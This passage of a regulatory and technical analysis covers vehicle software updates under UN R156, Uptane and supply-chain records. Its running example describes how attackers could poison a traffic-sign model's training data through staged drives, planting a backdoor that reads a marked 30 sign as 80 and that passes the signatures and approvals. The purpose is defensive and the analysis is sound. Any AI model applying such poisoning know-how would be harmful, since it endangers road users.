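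Paragraph 7.1.1.5 requires a process for identifying how the updated system and other systems depend on each other. The EU made R156 part of its approval requirements on the grounds that an update may affect other approved systems in the vehicle. Updates to perception models are especially likely to do so because one network often serves several functions. Suppose the sign reader in the example shares its first layers with a pedestrian detector used for emergency braking, which has its own approval under UN Regulation No. 152. Retraining those layers on sign images also changes what the pedestrian detector receives. The maker can avoid this by retraining only the last layers, which serve the sign reader alone.

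The maker must then identify the target vehicles (7.1.1.6) and confirm that the update is compatible with their last known hardware and software (7.1.1.7). For ordinary software, compatibility mostly means that the program installs and runs, but a retrained model can run on a car and still perform badly. If 60,000 of the 500,000 cars have an older camera, and most of the new training images come from the newer one, the model may get better on the other 440,000 cars and worse on those 60,000. Paragraph 7.1.1.7 refers to the vehicle's configuration and does not mention accuracy, so a maker that wants to catch this problem has to test the model separately for each camera version.

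### Whether the update affects an approved system

Paragraph 7.1.1.8 requires the maker to assess whether the update will affect any approved system. The maker must consider the parameters that define the system and those on which its approval was based. These are set out in the regulation for that system, which in the example is UN Regulation No. 171. Under that regulation, vehicles belong to the same type if they do not differ in essential aspects such as the system's characteristics and design. Retraining does not change the design, but its effect on the characteristics is less clear. For example, the regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise an object, and better weights may increase it. If the maker declared a range of 80 metres, the declaration is still true as a minimum when the new model's range is 90 metres, but false when it is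 70.

Engineers can compare the old and new versions of ordinary code line by line to see which functions changed. Retraining, however, may slightly alter millions of weights, and a list of those differences does not show whether the model now classifies a 30 speed-limit sign differently. The manufacturer therefore has to infer the update's effects from tests, and can assess only the effects those tests reveal.

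Paragraph 7.1.1.9 also requires the maker to assess whether the update adds, alters or enables functions that were not present or enabled at type approval. The maker must consider whether entries in the information package (the documents supporting the approval) need changing, whether test results "no longer cover the vehicle", and whether a changed function affects the approval.

The point about test results is the hardest to apply to a retrained model. The more plausible of two readings is that old results still cover the vehicle if the maker has good reason to expect the same result from a repeated test. A maker can provide that reason by repeating the tests itself. On the other, literal reading, the old results never cover the new model, because the authority had tested a network with different weights, so every retraining would call the approval into question. But other parts of R156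 imply that some updates to approved systems leave their approvals intact. The maker must record whether it sought an approval for the update, which would be pointless if it always had to seek one, and the RXSWIN changes only if a modification leads to an extension or a new approval.

Paragraph 7.1.1.10 covers whether an update affects other systems that the car needs for safe and continued operation, and whether it adds or alters functions compared with when the car was registered. Suppose a model changes every quarter, and each version gives different answers from the previous one on 1% of a fixed set of images. Engineers who compare each version only with the previous one will see twelve minor changes in three years, but the twelfth version may differ from the approved one on as much as 12% of the images. Paragraph 7.1.1.9 refers to type approval and 7.1.1.10 to registration, so the maker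 should keep the model from each date and test the new one against both.

### Records, verification and validation

For each update, paragraph 7.1.2.5 requires a record with nine entries. In the example, the maker could write that the purpose is to read speed-limit signs more accurately and that the update may affect the assistance function, which has an approval under No. 171. The maker could add that the function still meets the requirements, so it did not seek a further approval. It would also record how the cars install the update and confirm that the model passed verification and validation. The maker could complete every entry honestly without knowing that the model was corrupted.

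The record must also confirm that the update "will be conducted safely and securely", which concerns the installation. Paragraph 7.1.4.1 also concerns installation and requires the maker to show how it assesses whether an over-the-air update conducted during driving would affect safety. A corrupted model can install safely in a parked car and still misread a marked sign later.

Of the three paragraphs on security, 7.1.3.1 and 7.1.3.2 require protection against manipulation of the update and the update process. Makers mainly provide this protection through signatures and access control. Paragraph 7.1.3.3 requires the maker to show that it uses appropriate processes "to verify and validate software functionality and code". An update that changes only weights contains no new code to review, so the maker has only functionality to check. R156 does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum number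 of test images or a maximum error rate. The authority judges the maker's process when it assesses the SUMS, possibly years before the maker trains the model.

Without waiting for a rule to require it, a maker could add to the record which set of images it used, which version of the labelling rule produced the labels, and which earlier weights the training started from. Paragraph 7.1.1.1 requires the maker to hold information relevant to R156 securely and provide it on request. If the maker relies on its data checks to show that its validation is appropriate, an authority can reasonably demand the records of those checks as well.

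### What the RXSWIN identifies

The maker defines a separate RXSWIN for each approval. The X stands for the number of the regulation, so the assistance function in the example would have an R171SWIN. A register lists all the software the identifier covers before and after an update, with version numbers and hashes (7.1.2.3). An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port. The maker must be able to give the register to authorities for purposes such as recalls, market surveillance and periodic inspection (7.1.1.12).

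Under paragraph 7.2.1.2.1 of the 2021 text, the RXSWIN must change when the maker modifies approval-relevant software and the modification leads to an extension or a new approval. A routine retraining that needs neither can leave it unchanged, so all twelve models released under one SUMS certificate could have the same R171SWIN. An inspector comparing a car running the corrupted model with one still running its clean predecessor would then read the same identifier in both. The register would show two different hashes, but the inspector would have to request the register to see them.

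The inspector can learn more from a car that does not store an RXSWIN, because the corrupted model would appear under its own version number. For such a car, the maker must declare the software versions to the authority, update the declaration with every new version, and make the version numbers readable through the diagnostic port (7.2.1.2.2).

Even an identifier that changed with every update would not show how the model was trained. Suppose the maker trains the model twice from the same starting weights, once with the 400 manipulated images and once without them. The two files have different hashes, but nobody can tell from the hashes which file is corrupted. Once somebody has found the fault in another way, the maker can use the identifiers to look up which cars have the file.

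### From no effect to a new approval

Together, these paragraphs amount to a decision tree, although R156 does not present them as one. An extension here is an authority's decision that an existing approval also covers a modified vehicle.

1. The maker establishes whether the update changes an approved system or one on which an approved system depends. If it does neither, the maker records this and can release the update.
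2. If an approved system is involved, the maker checks whether the update changes the parameters behind the approval, a function, an entry in the information package or the validity of a test result. If it changes none of them, the existing approval still covers the car and the RXSWIN can stay the same.
3. If it changes any of them, the maker checks whether the system still meets its regulation. If it does not, the maker cannot release the update under that approval.
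4. If the system still meets its regulation, the maker applies for an extension or, if the system has changed so much that it is a different type, for a new approval. Either of these leads to a new RXSWIN.

The tree applies separately to each approval. For the shared network, the maker would go through it once for the assistance function under No. 171 and once for emergency braking under No. 152, and the answers could differ.

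Under paragraph 8.1 of R156, the maker must notify the authority of any modification of the vehicle type that affects its technical performance or the documentation R156 requires. Quarterly retraining does not trigger this duty, even though every update adds to the documentation, because a vehicle type under R156 depends on the maker's designation and the essential design of the update process (paragraph 2.1), and new weights change neither. The update can instead affect the approval for the assistance function, and section 11 of No. 171 contains the rules for extending that approval. The EU has also added No. 171 to its list of requirements for the approval of whole vehicles.

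### The example with the fault unknown and known

The maker's new model scores 97.5% on test images, compared with 97.0% for the old one. The table shows how the maker would assess the same file of weights with only its test results, and how it would assess the file if it had somehow learned that the model reads a marked 30 sign as 80.

| Point to assess | Fault unknown | Fault known |
|---|---|---|
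| Approved system involved (7.1.1.8) | Yes, the assistance function | Yes, the assistance function |
| Parameters behind the approval (7.1.1.8) | Unchanged | Unchanged on paper |
| Functions (7.1.1.9) | The same function, slightly more accurate | Altered, because a mark can now raise the speed limit the car assumes |
| Earlier test results (7.1.1.9(b)) | Still valid, since the maker repeated the tests with similar results | No longer valid for signs with the mark |
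| Verification and validation (7.1.2.5(i)) | Passed | Failed |
| Result | Release without an application; RXSWIN unchanged | No release |

The two columns differ only in what the maker knows; the weights, the hash and the behaviour of the cars would be identical. The processes in paragraph 7.1 work correctly in both situations, but they can take the fault into account only if somebody has already found it.

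No authority examines the model in either situation. When the fault is unknown, the maker sees no need to apply, and when it is known, the maker has nothing it would want an authority to approve. Even if the maker applied, the authority might not find the fault. If the same update also taught the model to read electronic signs above motorways, for example, the maker would apply for an extension to cover the new function. The authority might test the electronic signs thoroughly, but it would have no reason to test a 30 sign with the attackers' mark on it.

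A maker might still argue that the known fault does not affect the approval because the mark is an external disturbance, but this argument is weak. UNECE's introduction to No. 171 explains that some requirements begin with "the system shall aim to" because external disturbances may lead to varying results. If the requirement for reading speed limits is of this kind, an occasional misreading does not breach it. However, dirt makes a sign harder to read, whereas the mark makes the model give a particular wrong answer that it learned in training. Even if the mark is an external disturbance, the model's response to it is in the weights, which the maker can change.

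Assessment is harder when the maker only suspects a problem. For example, a reviewer may have found four 30 signs labelled 80 in the sample from the training set, while every test of the finished model gives normal results. R156 does not specify how certain the maker must be before it treats an update as affecting an approved system. Paragraph 7.1.2.5(b) helps a little, because it requires the maker to record the systems and functions that the update "may affect", which includes uncertain effects. But every new version of the sign reader may affect the assistance function, so an entry saying this would not draw anyone's attention to the four labels.

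### The 01 series of amendments

The 01 series revises the rules on the RXSWIN. In the 2021 text, these rules apply only where a vehicle type uses an RXSWIN, so a manufacturer can do without one. A proposal in April 2024 would have made the RXSWIN mandatory and allowed countries to phase out the first registration of vehicles without it by 2028 (GlobalAutoRegs). The text that succeeded came from France. GRVA adopted it in June 2025, subject to further review that September, and only took note of an alternative from OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers (GlobalAutoRegs). WP.29 adopted the series in November 2025 with 42 votes in favour and none against (GlobalAutoRegs).

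A working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs interprets the new series as requiring an RXSWIN for every approval that a maker assesses during the process of updating registered vehicles, unless the maker plans no software updates for that system. In the example, the shared network would require one identifier for the assistance function and another for emergency braking, even if the maker concluded that the new weights did not affect braking. The two identifiers would at least show that the maker had considered both systems.

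The same paper proposes deleting the duty to declare software versions each time they change, because makers already declare the versions for each regulation following changes to R.E.3, the resolution of common definitions for UN vehicle regulations. However, if makers did not repeat these declarations after every update, authorities could lose the only routine sign that a maker had replaced a model without changing its RXSWIN.

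Manufacturers may have to revise their SUMS to meet the 01 series, so the declaration and the certificate must state which series they refer to (GlobalAutoRegs). The task force on cyber security and software updates also proposed aligning the R156 interpretation document with the new series and submitted the text to WP.29's June 2026 session. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the text includes guidance on assessing how an update affects a vehicle's compliance.

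The 01 series has been in force since 4 June 2026, but the EU deadlines refer to the original version. *Omzendbrief DRV/2026-03* (2026), from Belgium's road transport authority, the Directoraat-generaal Wegvervoer en Verkeersveiligheid, sets rules for leftover stocks of new vehicles that did not comply with the original version by the EU deadline of 7 July 2026. A maker selling in Europe may therefore have older SUMS processes for some time.

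The EU deadlines also give makers a reason to classify updates as minor. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, R156 became compulsory for all new EU vehicle types in July 2024. For new complete vehicles, the July 2026 deadline applies only if the maker carries out updates after registration that affect approved characteristics. A maker that considers every retraining to have no such effect could conclude that R156 is not compulsory for its cars of older types. Whether the maker needs a SUMS would then depend on how it classifies updates, although the SUMS is supposed to ensure that it classifies them properly.

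### Software identification in the other regulations

The RXSWIN is more useful if the regulation for each system also refers to it. In November 2025, WP.29 added an annex on software updates and identification to R.E.3, and France urged the working groups to amend their regulations to match (GlobalAutoRegs). UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) would amend thirteen regulations in this way, including Nos. 152 and 171.

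Under the proposal, the maker would give the Technical Service the test reports and information on the hardware and software that influence performance. This would make it easier to establish which model the authority tested, and so whether the results still apply to the car. The approval form for No. 171 would have an entry for the R171SWIN. Makers could also obtain separate approvals for software in registered cars and in new ones, for example after the regulation has changed. That could soon matter for the example, because No. 171 changes often. GRVA sent a second series of amendments to No. 171 to a vote in June 2026, and China's representative had asked whether there was evidence that the earlier series was safe enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

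Under another provision, if the maker stopped building a car but obtained further extensions for software updates to registered cars, production would not count as definitively discontinued. The maker could then keep extending the approval for as long as it retrained the model.

GRVA discussed the proposal in September 2026 but did not adopt it. The session report in UNECE's *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* records only that a revised text will go to the group's next session. One change listed there would drop a requirement that vehicles approved under No. 171 comply with the 01 series of R156 or a later one. Another would extend the identification rules to earlier versions of No. 171. Neither the original proposal nor the changes, as summarised, would require information about training data.

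In February 2026, the representative of OICA, the vehicle manufacturers' association, questioned the value of adding RXSWIN provisions to every regulation and warned of circular references to R156 (GlobalAutoRegs). The French representative replied that WP.29 had set no deadline but wanted the working groups to act in a timely manner.

### How large a change should reopen an approval

In June 2024, WP.29 adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), the closest it has come to a rule for retrained models. The document recommends that manufacturers validate and assess AI systems before deployment, and that software updates "shall not significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification", but it gives no measure of "significantly".

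The document is guidance, although it uses the word "shall". It began as a draft resolution, and GRVA changed the title in January 2024 to reflect how far the work had matured. The session reports reproduced with it show that members disagreed about its status. OICA wanted WP.29 to endorse it as a first foundation, while Canada and the European Commission thought this was unnecessary because the text would keep changing with the technology. The United Kingdom wanted to add best practices and more detail on how to assess AI. In June 2025, GRVA members were still discussing whether to set up a separate group on AI.

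Authorities have concentrated on making updates traceable. An action plan from a November 2025 workshop notes that R156 requires evidence of compliance at specific points in time, not only when a vehicle goes on the market. It proposes a numbering system for approval extensions resulting from software updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. OICA and CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, submitted papers in early 2025 on updates that add functions after registration, but a retrained sign reader adds no function. None of the titles or summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' list of R156 documents from mid-2024 to May 2026 mentions retrained models.

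At the strict end, an authority could treat any change of weights as significant, because nobody can tell from the weights which behaviour has changed. Every retrained model would then have to go before an authority, which would be slow and expensive. A maker whose network serves three approved functions would need twelve extensions a year for each vehicle type, and while it waited for them, its cars would keep making errors that it had already corrected. At the lenient end, an authority could treat a change as significant only if it altered what the maker declares about the system. That fits the definition of a vehicle type in No. 171, but the maker could then replace the model indefinitely without involving an authority.

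A numerical threshold seems the obvious compromise, but the result depends on what the maker counts. Suppose it tests both models on 100,000 images. The old model is right on 97,000 and the new one on 97,500, a change of 0.5%. Behind this small gain, the new model may have corrected 1,500 errors and introduced 1,000 new ones, so that 2.5% of the answers changed:

net change = 1,500 − 1,000 = 500, or 0.5%

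total change = 1,500 + 1,000 = 2,500, or 2.5%

With a threshold of 1%, the maker would have to apply for an extension if it counted the total change but not if it counted the net change. The total is the better measure, since a driver who meets one of the 1,000 new errors does not benefit from the 1,500 corrections elsewhere. A reasonable rule would also give more weight to errors such as reading a 30 sign as 80, which is much more dangerous than the reverse.

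The backdoor does not affect either figure if no test image contains the mark. Lowering the threshold would send more harmless updates to the authority without making it more likely to receive the corrupted one.

An authority could instead base the rule on how the maker produces the model, requiring a new assessment when the maker adds a source of images or changes how it labels them. In the example, this rule would have required a new assessment in the quarter when the maker began to derive speed limits from how customers drive. An examiner who read a description of that change could have asked what happens if a customer deliberately speeds past a sign.

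## What a signature on an update proves and what it leaves out

Once the maker has recorded that the new model needs no further approval, it signs the file of weights and sends it to the fleet. The cars refuse any file without a valid signature, so an attacker who breaks into the download server cannot simply substitute a different sign-reading model. Yet the corrupted model in the invented example passes this check in every car, because the signature is calculated from the finished file and the maker's private key, not from the data used to train the model.

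### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, which programs usually display as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one weight in a model from 0.513 to 0.514 gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. A car that has the correct hash can therefore check an 80-megabyte file by hashing it and comparing 64 characters.

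The car still needs a trustworthy way to learn the right hash, because an attacker who replaces the file could replace an attached hash as well. A digital signature solves this problem. The maker generates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and stores the public key in every car. For a file m with the hash H(m), it computes

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

and sends s along with the file. The car hashes the file it received and runs

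Verify(public key, H(m), s).

Verification succeeds only if someone computed s from exactly this hash with the matching private key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so an attacker who extracts it from a car still cannot sign an update.

A valid signature therefore proves that somebody with the private key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since. If the maker has kept the key safe and signs only what it has approved, then the maker approved this file. The training images, labels and model's answers do not appear in either formula, so they cannot affect the result.

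*Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (Halder, Ghosal and Conti, 2019) reports that Tesla introduced code signing after researchers took remote control of a Model S through its wi-fi. The requirements it lists for an update all concern the package and its delivery: authenticity, integrity, protection against the replay of old packages, confidentiality, and a record of installations that nobody can later deny.

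### How a car checks an update under Uptane

A single signing key is a weak defence if it sits on a server that attackers can reach. Uptane, an open standard for securing vehicle updates, reduces this risk by dividing the signing among several keys. It is a Linux Foundation project, and version 2.1.0 dates from June 2023.

According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems let a maker either tailor updates to each car on demand or limit the damage from a break-in, but not both. Uptane uses two repositories to do both. The Image repository holds all update files and signed metadata about them. People control it, change it fairly rarely and keep its signing keys offline. The automated Director repository looks up each car in a database and uses online keys to sign instructions on which file each of the car's computers should install.

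In Uptane's basic setup, a car accepts a file only if the signed metadata from both repositories match. An attacker who steals the Director repository's keys can choose among files the maker has already published but can't add a new one. Uptane's threat model covers attackers who take over one repository, but not both.

Each repository also has four signing roles. Root metadata lists the valid public keys and revokes old ones. Targets metadata gives each file's name, size and hash. Snapshot metadata records which versions of the Targets metadata belong together, so an attacker cannot combine incompatible updates. Timestamp metadata shows whether anything new is available.

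The signature on an old file remains valid, so the car also needs protection against old versions. All Uptane metadata have a version number and an expiry date. The expiry date limits how long an attacker can hide a newer release from a car by sending it old metadata. Uptane also recommends a release counter for each file, so that a car can reject a version older than the one it has. This would matter after the maker had fixed the sign reader, because the attackers would want cars to return to the corrupted version. But it also stops the maker from sending out the clean predecessor again, so the maker would have to publish the old weights as a new release with a higher number.

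Some computers in a car are too weak to do all these checks, so they verify only one signature. According to Uptane, these computers have no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key. A computer that runs a neural network on camera images should be powerful enough for the full procedure.

### The corrupted model passes every check

Suppose the corrupted model is the maker's ninth release and the maker uses Uptane in full. A car with the eighth release goes through the following steps:

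1. It checks the signing keys against the Root metadata. They are the maker's own keys, and nobody has revoked them.
2. It checks the expiry dates and version numbers of the metadata. The maker has just issued the metadata, so they are current.
3. It verifies the Targets metadata from the Image repository. An engineer signed them with the offline key after the model scored 97.5% in the maker's tests.
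4. It compares them with the Targets metadata from the Director. Both give the same name, size and hash, and the Director's metadata name this car's camera computer.
5. It checks the release counter, which has risen from 8 to 9, and the list of compatible hardware, which includes this computer.
6. It downloads the file and computes the hash, which matches because nobody has touched the file since the engineer signed the metadata.

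The car then installs the model, and nothing in this procedure has failed. The cars accept every file that the maker releases correctly, and the maker released this one because it had passed the tests. Longer keys would not prevent this attack, because the attackers never forged a signature. They had finished their work when the cars uploaded the staged clips, weeks before the update file existed.

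The signer may also know little about the training data. Uptane lets a carmaker delegate signing to a supplier, and *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes third parties in continuous contact with the carmaker to operate updates. If a camera supplier trains and signs the model while the carmaker labels the clips, the supplier may never have examined the labels used to train the model it signs.

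### Stolen keys, swapped files and tampered training servers

Other attacks also end with a validly signed harmful file, but each leaves evidence that the staged drives do not.

An attacker with a stolen key can sign a file that the maker never produced. The maker can detect such a file by comparing the files in circulation with its list of releases, and then revoke the key. In the example, the file is on the maker's list, so this comparison would not flag it.

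If an employee swaps the weights after testing but before signing, the signature will be valid for a file the maker never tested. To prevent this, the maker can record the hash of the file it tested and sign only a file with that hash. In the example, the maker tested and signed the same file.

A tampered training server is harder to expose, because the harmful file is the one that comes out of training and goes into testing. With ordinary code, a second team can build the program on a separate system and compare hashes. This is difficult with neural networks because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences produce different weights. The team would have to force an exactly repeatable run, which is usually slower, or compare the two models' behaviour. Neither method helps against poisoned data, because a second model trained honestly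 on the same 2,000,000 images would probably learn the same exception.

R156 covers most of these attacks without naming a technique. In the 2021 text that Glama reproduces, paragraph 7.2.1.1 requires protection of an update's authenticity and integrity to "reasonably prevent" its compromise and to prevent invalid updates. The definition of integrity validation data (2.11) includes checksums as well as hashes. A plain checksum catches transmission errors but would hardly satisfy 7.2.1.1, because an attacker can recompute it. The authority or its Technical Service must also test a vehicle to verify that the maker implemented the measures it documented (5.1.1). A tester might change one byte of an update and see whether the car refuses it, but a car running the corrupted model would pass that test.

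ISO 24089 covers the same attacks from the organisation's side. The final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), requires cybersecurity management for update engineering and refers to ISO/SAE 21434. It extends that standard's definition of cybersecurity to the infrastructure that supports updates, so it covers signing servers, although ISO/SAE 21434 excludes back-end servers. A catalogue summary of ISO's *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* lists data integrity during a package's assembly and deployment as an important topic. The standard doesn't prescribe Uptane or any other technology.

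ISO 24089 defines software to include "associated data", which covers weights. But its scope excludes the development of software for vehicle functions, except for software update engineering itself. The more natural reading is that retraining a sign reader is developing a vehicle function, and that the standard applies from the moment the maker packages the finished weights. An assessor could still use the exception to argue that a retraining run develops an update package and is therefore covered. Uptane, whose purpose is secure delivery, similarly excludes malware inside a trusted package and compromise of the build system.

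| Attack | Signature valid? | What could expose it | R156 | ISO 24089 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File altered on its way to the car | No | The car's own check | 7.2.1.1 | Covered, as deployment |
| Stolen signing key | Yes | Comparison with the maker's list of releases | 7.1.3.2 and 7.2.1.1 | Covered, as infrastructure |
| File swapped before signing | Yes | Comparison with the hash of the tested file | 7.1.3.1 | Covered, as package assembly |
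| Tampered training server | Yes | A second training run on a separate system | 7.1.3.1, on most readings | Probably outside |
| Staged drives | Yes | Examination of the data or the model's behaviour | Disputed | Probably outside |

### Does paragraph 7.1.3.1 reach back to training data?

Paragraph 7.1.3.1 of R156 requires the manufacturer to demonstrate the process it uses to protect updates to "reasonably prevent manipulation before the update process is initiated". R156 doesn't define "manipulation" or "update process", or state how early the protection must begin.

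A broad reading fits the paragraph's purpose better. If protection began only with the finished package, the duty would cover perhaps a few days between packaging and release. It would not cover an attacker who altered the source code, the training server or the training data a day earlier, although the result in the car would be the same. Row 12.3 of R155's Annex 5 already covers software manipulated before an update, even when the update process itself is intact, and a maker would reasonably treat this threat the same way under both regulations.

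The wording favors the narrow reading. Paragraph 7.1.3.1 protects software updates, and paragraph 2.3 defines an update as a package, which does not yet exist while the cars are still collecting images. Paragraph 7.1.3.2 expressly includes "development of the update delivery system", which suggests that the drafters mentioned development when they meant to cover it. Paragraph 7.1.3.1 does not mention the development of the software itself, and 7.1.3.3 addresses the software's quality by requiring appropriate verification and validation.

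The broad reading is more convincing for images and labels that the maker already holds. Somebody who changes 400 labels on a server tampers with the material the maker uses to produce the update, and access control and logs are reasonable ways to prevent that. The broad reading is much weaker for staged drives, because the attackers touch nothing the maker holds. R155 covers such gaps by requiring the maker to consider any other relevant risk, but R156 has no similar clause. An authority that wants to ask about staged scenes has a better basis in paragraph 7.1.3.3, which lets it question whether tests that ignore such scenes are appropriate.

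The R156 interpretation document is unlikely to settle whether the protection required by paragraph 7.1.3.1 extends to training data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA rejected a clarification of another paragraph in September 2020 because the interpretation document should not indirectly add requirements. Manufacturers could make the same objection to guidance on training data. A manufacturer can avoid the dispute by stating in its software update management system (SUMS) that protection under 7.1.3.1 begins when a clip reaches its servers.

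### What a release record could contain

The engineer who approves the ninth release sees a file, a hash and a test report. The maker could create a signed record of how it produced the file by expanding the extra entries suggested earlier for its R156 documentation.

The record would first identify the dataset. The maker can hash each image together with its label and store the hashes in a list. For 2,000,000 images at 32 bytes per hash, the list is 64 megabytes. A single hash of that list identifies the whole dataset. If anyone later changes one label from 30 to 80, the hash of the list no longer matches.

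For each image, the record could give a pseudonym for the car, the date, the place and the version of the upload rule. It could also say whether the label came from a person, a larger network or the driver's speed. For the training run, it would list hashes of the starting weights, the training program and its settings, and the finished model.

The approver won't read two million entries but could ask for a summary. In the example, it might show that the maker had begun to derive labels from driving, and that 400 images of signs the old model read as 30 were now labeled 80 because of the driver's speed. If the attackers used five cars, each would have supplied 80 of these images, twenty times the fleet average, which would be a good reason to look at the pictures. If they used 100 cars, each would have supplied only four, and the sources would look ordinary.

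Uptane's Targets metadata may contain custom fields, so the maker could include the hash of such a record there, which would bind the record to the file that the cars install. Uptane also lets the maker require signatures from several roles on the Image repository. One role could belong to a person responsible for the training data, and cars would then reject a model that this person had not signed. The additional signature is useful only if that person checks something the release engineer has not.

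Detailed records reduce privacy, since a list of cars, places and dates shows where customers drove. If a customer withdraws consent and the maker deletes the clips, the clips' hashes can remain in the record, but nobody can inspect the images again.

### in-toto, SLSA, model signing and AI bills of materials

Software developers already have tools for much of this. In in-toto, an open framework for supply-chain records, whoever performs a step signs a statement containing the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the permitted steps and who may perform them. A verifier can then check that the output of each step is the input of the next. For a sign reader, the steps might be collection, labelling, training, testing and packaging. If somebody swapped the weights between testing and packaging, the hashes would not match. The same check would expose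 labels changed after the labelling step, unless the attacker also controlled the key for that step.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a customer can trust a record of how a company built its software. The first build level requires a record to exist. The second requires the build service to generate and sign it, and the third also requires the service to isolate each build so that the people who start it can't forge the record. A training service could meet the third level and still train on the 400 images, because the build levels don't grade the quality of the inputs.

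The Open Source Security Foundation, which also maintains SLSA, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. This adds little for a car that already uses Uptane. It is more useful earlier, when a carmaker receives a pretrained network from a supplier and wants to verify that it has the version the supplier released.

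An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its datasets and the earlier model from which training started. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software component lists, both have fields for models and datasets. In *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, a presentation for the testing company DEKRA, Wallace Ruiz recommends using AI bills of materials, supplier verification and traceability against supply-chain attacks. For data poisoning, he recommends validating and cleaning the data, adversarial training, version control and integrity checks. This division is sensible because a list of datasets can reveal an unexpected supplier, but not an unexpected mark on a sign in the training data. He also says that an existing certification scheme for connected devices still needs AI-specific requirements for retraining, among other areas.

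The clearest automotive application so far is Scudo, which combines Uptane with in-toto. The Uptane community has approved it as an addition to the standard that could become a formal recommendation. Scudo protects the steps a company takes to produce its software as well as the software's delivery. To cover a retrained model, a maker would have to define data collection and labelling as separate steps and decide what counts as a valid result for each.

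### A truthful record of a staged scene

Suppose the maker does all of this, and one of the 400 images shows a speed limit sign that reads 30. The record correctly shows that a particular customer's car filmed the sign on a Tuesday in March while travelling at 80 km/h, and that the labelling rule assigned the label 80. The car's signature on the clip is genuine, the hashes match at every step, and the training service used exactly the images on the list. The record contains the assigned label and how the rule arrived at it, but not the sign's actual value.

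Provenance records prove which data the maker used. They could prove that the data were correct only if the process included checking the labels against the traffic signs, for example by having a person look at the pictures. The signed record would then show that the person had looked, but the approver would still depend on that person's judgement.

The records are far more useful once somebody has found a marked sign. The maker can search for every clip recorded there, identify the cars that supplied the clips and look up those cars' other uploads. It can also list every model it trained on those clips, including later models that started from the corrupted weights. Without records, it would have to search millions of pictures for a small mark and might not know which pictures went into which release.

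## Testing a retrained model before release

Makers need to test a retrained model to find out what it learned, because their records show only which images they used to train it. Most makers start with a simple accuracy test, compare the new model with the old one, and then test the whole function in simulation and on a track. Fewer also test the model with altered signs or search directly for a backdoor.

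### Accuracy on images kept out of training

The basic test measures how often the model reads a sign correctly on images that it did not see in training. Suppose the maker in the invented example collects these images itself, with its own drivers and labellers, and the attackers' mark appears on a share q of them. The chance that none of n images contains the mark is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn).

If the mark appears on one image in a million, a test set of 100,000 images has a 90% chance of containing no marked images. For a 95% chance of at least one, the maker needs about three million images (3/q, where q is the fraction of images with the mark). At five seconds per image, one person would need 139 hours to label 100,000 images and about two working years to label three million.

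A single marked image in the test set would hardly help testers find a backdoor. A model with 97.5% accuracy gets 75,000 of three million images wrong, and the marked sign would be one more error among them. An independent test set is the right way to measure ordinary accuracy, but enlarging it does little to reveal a backdoor.

### Test images from the fleet

An easier way to build a test set is to set aside 100,000 of the 2,000,000 fleet images. At a poisoned share of 0.02%, about 20 of them come from the staged drives, so the test set almost certainly contains the mark. But the labelling rule gave these signs the label 80, so the corrupted model's output of 80 is scored as correct and a clean model's output of 30 is scored as wrong. The fault therefore raises the score by 0.02 percentage points when it should lower it, although the difference is too small to affect a release decision.

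Engineers often divide the images by location so that pictures of one sign don't end up in both training and testing. This is good practice, but it changes the odds that the test set includes the attackers' images. If the maker sets aside 5% of all sign locations for testing, the test set will contain, on average, one of the attackers' 20 signs, with all 20 of its images. The chance that it contains none of the 20 signs is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

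The labels matter more than the source of the images. If people relabel the 100,000 fleet images without seeing the rule's answers, they will label the 20 marked signs as 30, and the corrupted model will get all 20 wrong. Those 20 are easy to miss among 2,500 errors, so the maker should sort the errors by type. If the model normally reads a 30 as an 80 five times in such a set, it would now do so 25 times, and 20 of those images would show the same mark.

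A maker should keep two test sets. The first, collected and labeled outside the fleet pipeline, is for measuring accuracy. The second, drawn from the fleet images and relabeled by people, is for looking for manipulation. The second set does not help against a clean-label attack, because the marked signs in it really show 80 and the model reads them correctly.

### Comparison with the previous version

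The maker can also run the old and new models on all 2,000,000 fleet images and list the images whose output changed, which requires no labels. If 2.5% changed, the list has 50,000 images, too many to review, but the maker can start with the most dangerous type of change. Suppose the reading of a speed limit sign changed from 30 to 80 in 200 images for ordinary reasons, such as blur or a low sun. The 400 staged images bring the total to 600. One person can look through these in 50 minutes and would see the same mark in two-thirds of them.

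This check is probably the most useful for the effort it takes, because it uses the attackers' own images to detect the attack. It works only if the previous version is clean. If the attackers had already corrupted the eighth release, the eighth and ninth would agree on the marked signs, and none of those signs would appear on the list. The maker should therefore also compare each candidate with an older model, ideally one trained before the maker began deriving labels from driving. Here too, a clean-label attack would go undetected.

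### Simulation and track tests

In simulation, a program draws the road and the signs, and the model's outputs control a virtual car. The signs come from a library of pictures, which contains the attackers' mark only if somebody added it. Signs on a test track also carry the mark only if somebody put it there. If nobody did, a car that passes 40 signs 50 times each produces 2,000 readings of clean signs.

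These tests are more useful for measuring the consequences of a fault. Engineers can bypass the camera and give the assistance function a limit of 80 at a place where the map gives 30. If the virtual car accelerates, a wrong reading there is dangerous whether dirt or a backdoor causes it. If the function keeps to the lower of the two limits, the backdoor does much less harm. Engineers can run this test without knowing the mark that triggers the backdoor, and they need to repeat it only when the map or the function's other software changes.

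### Altered signs

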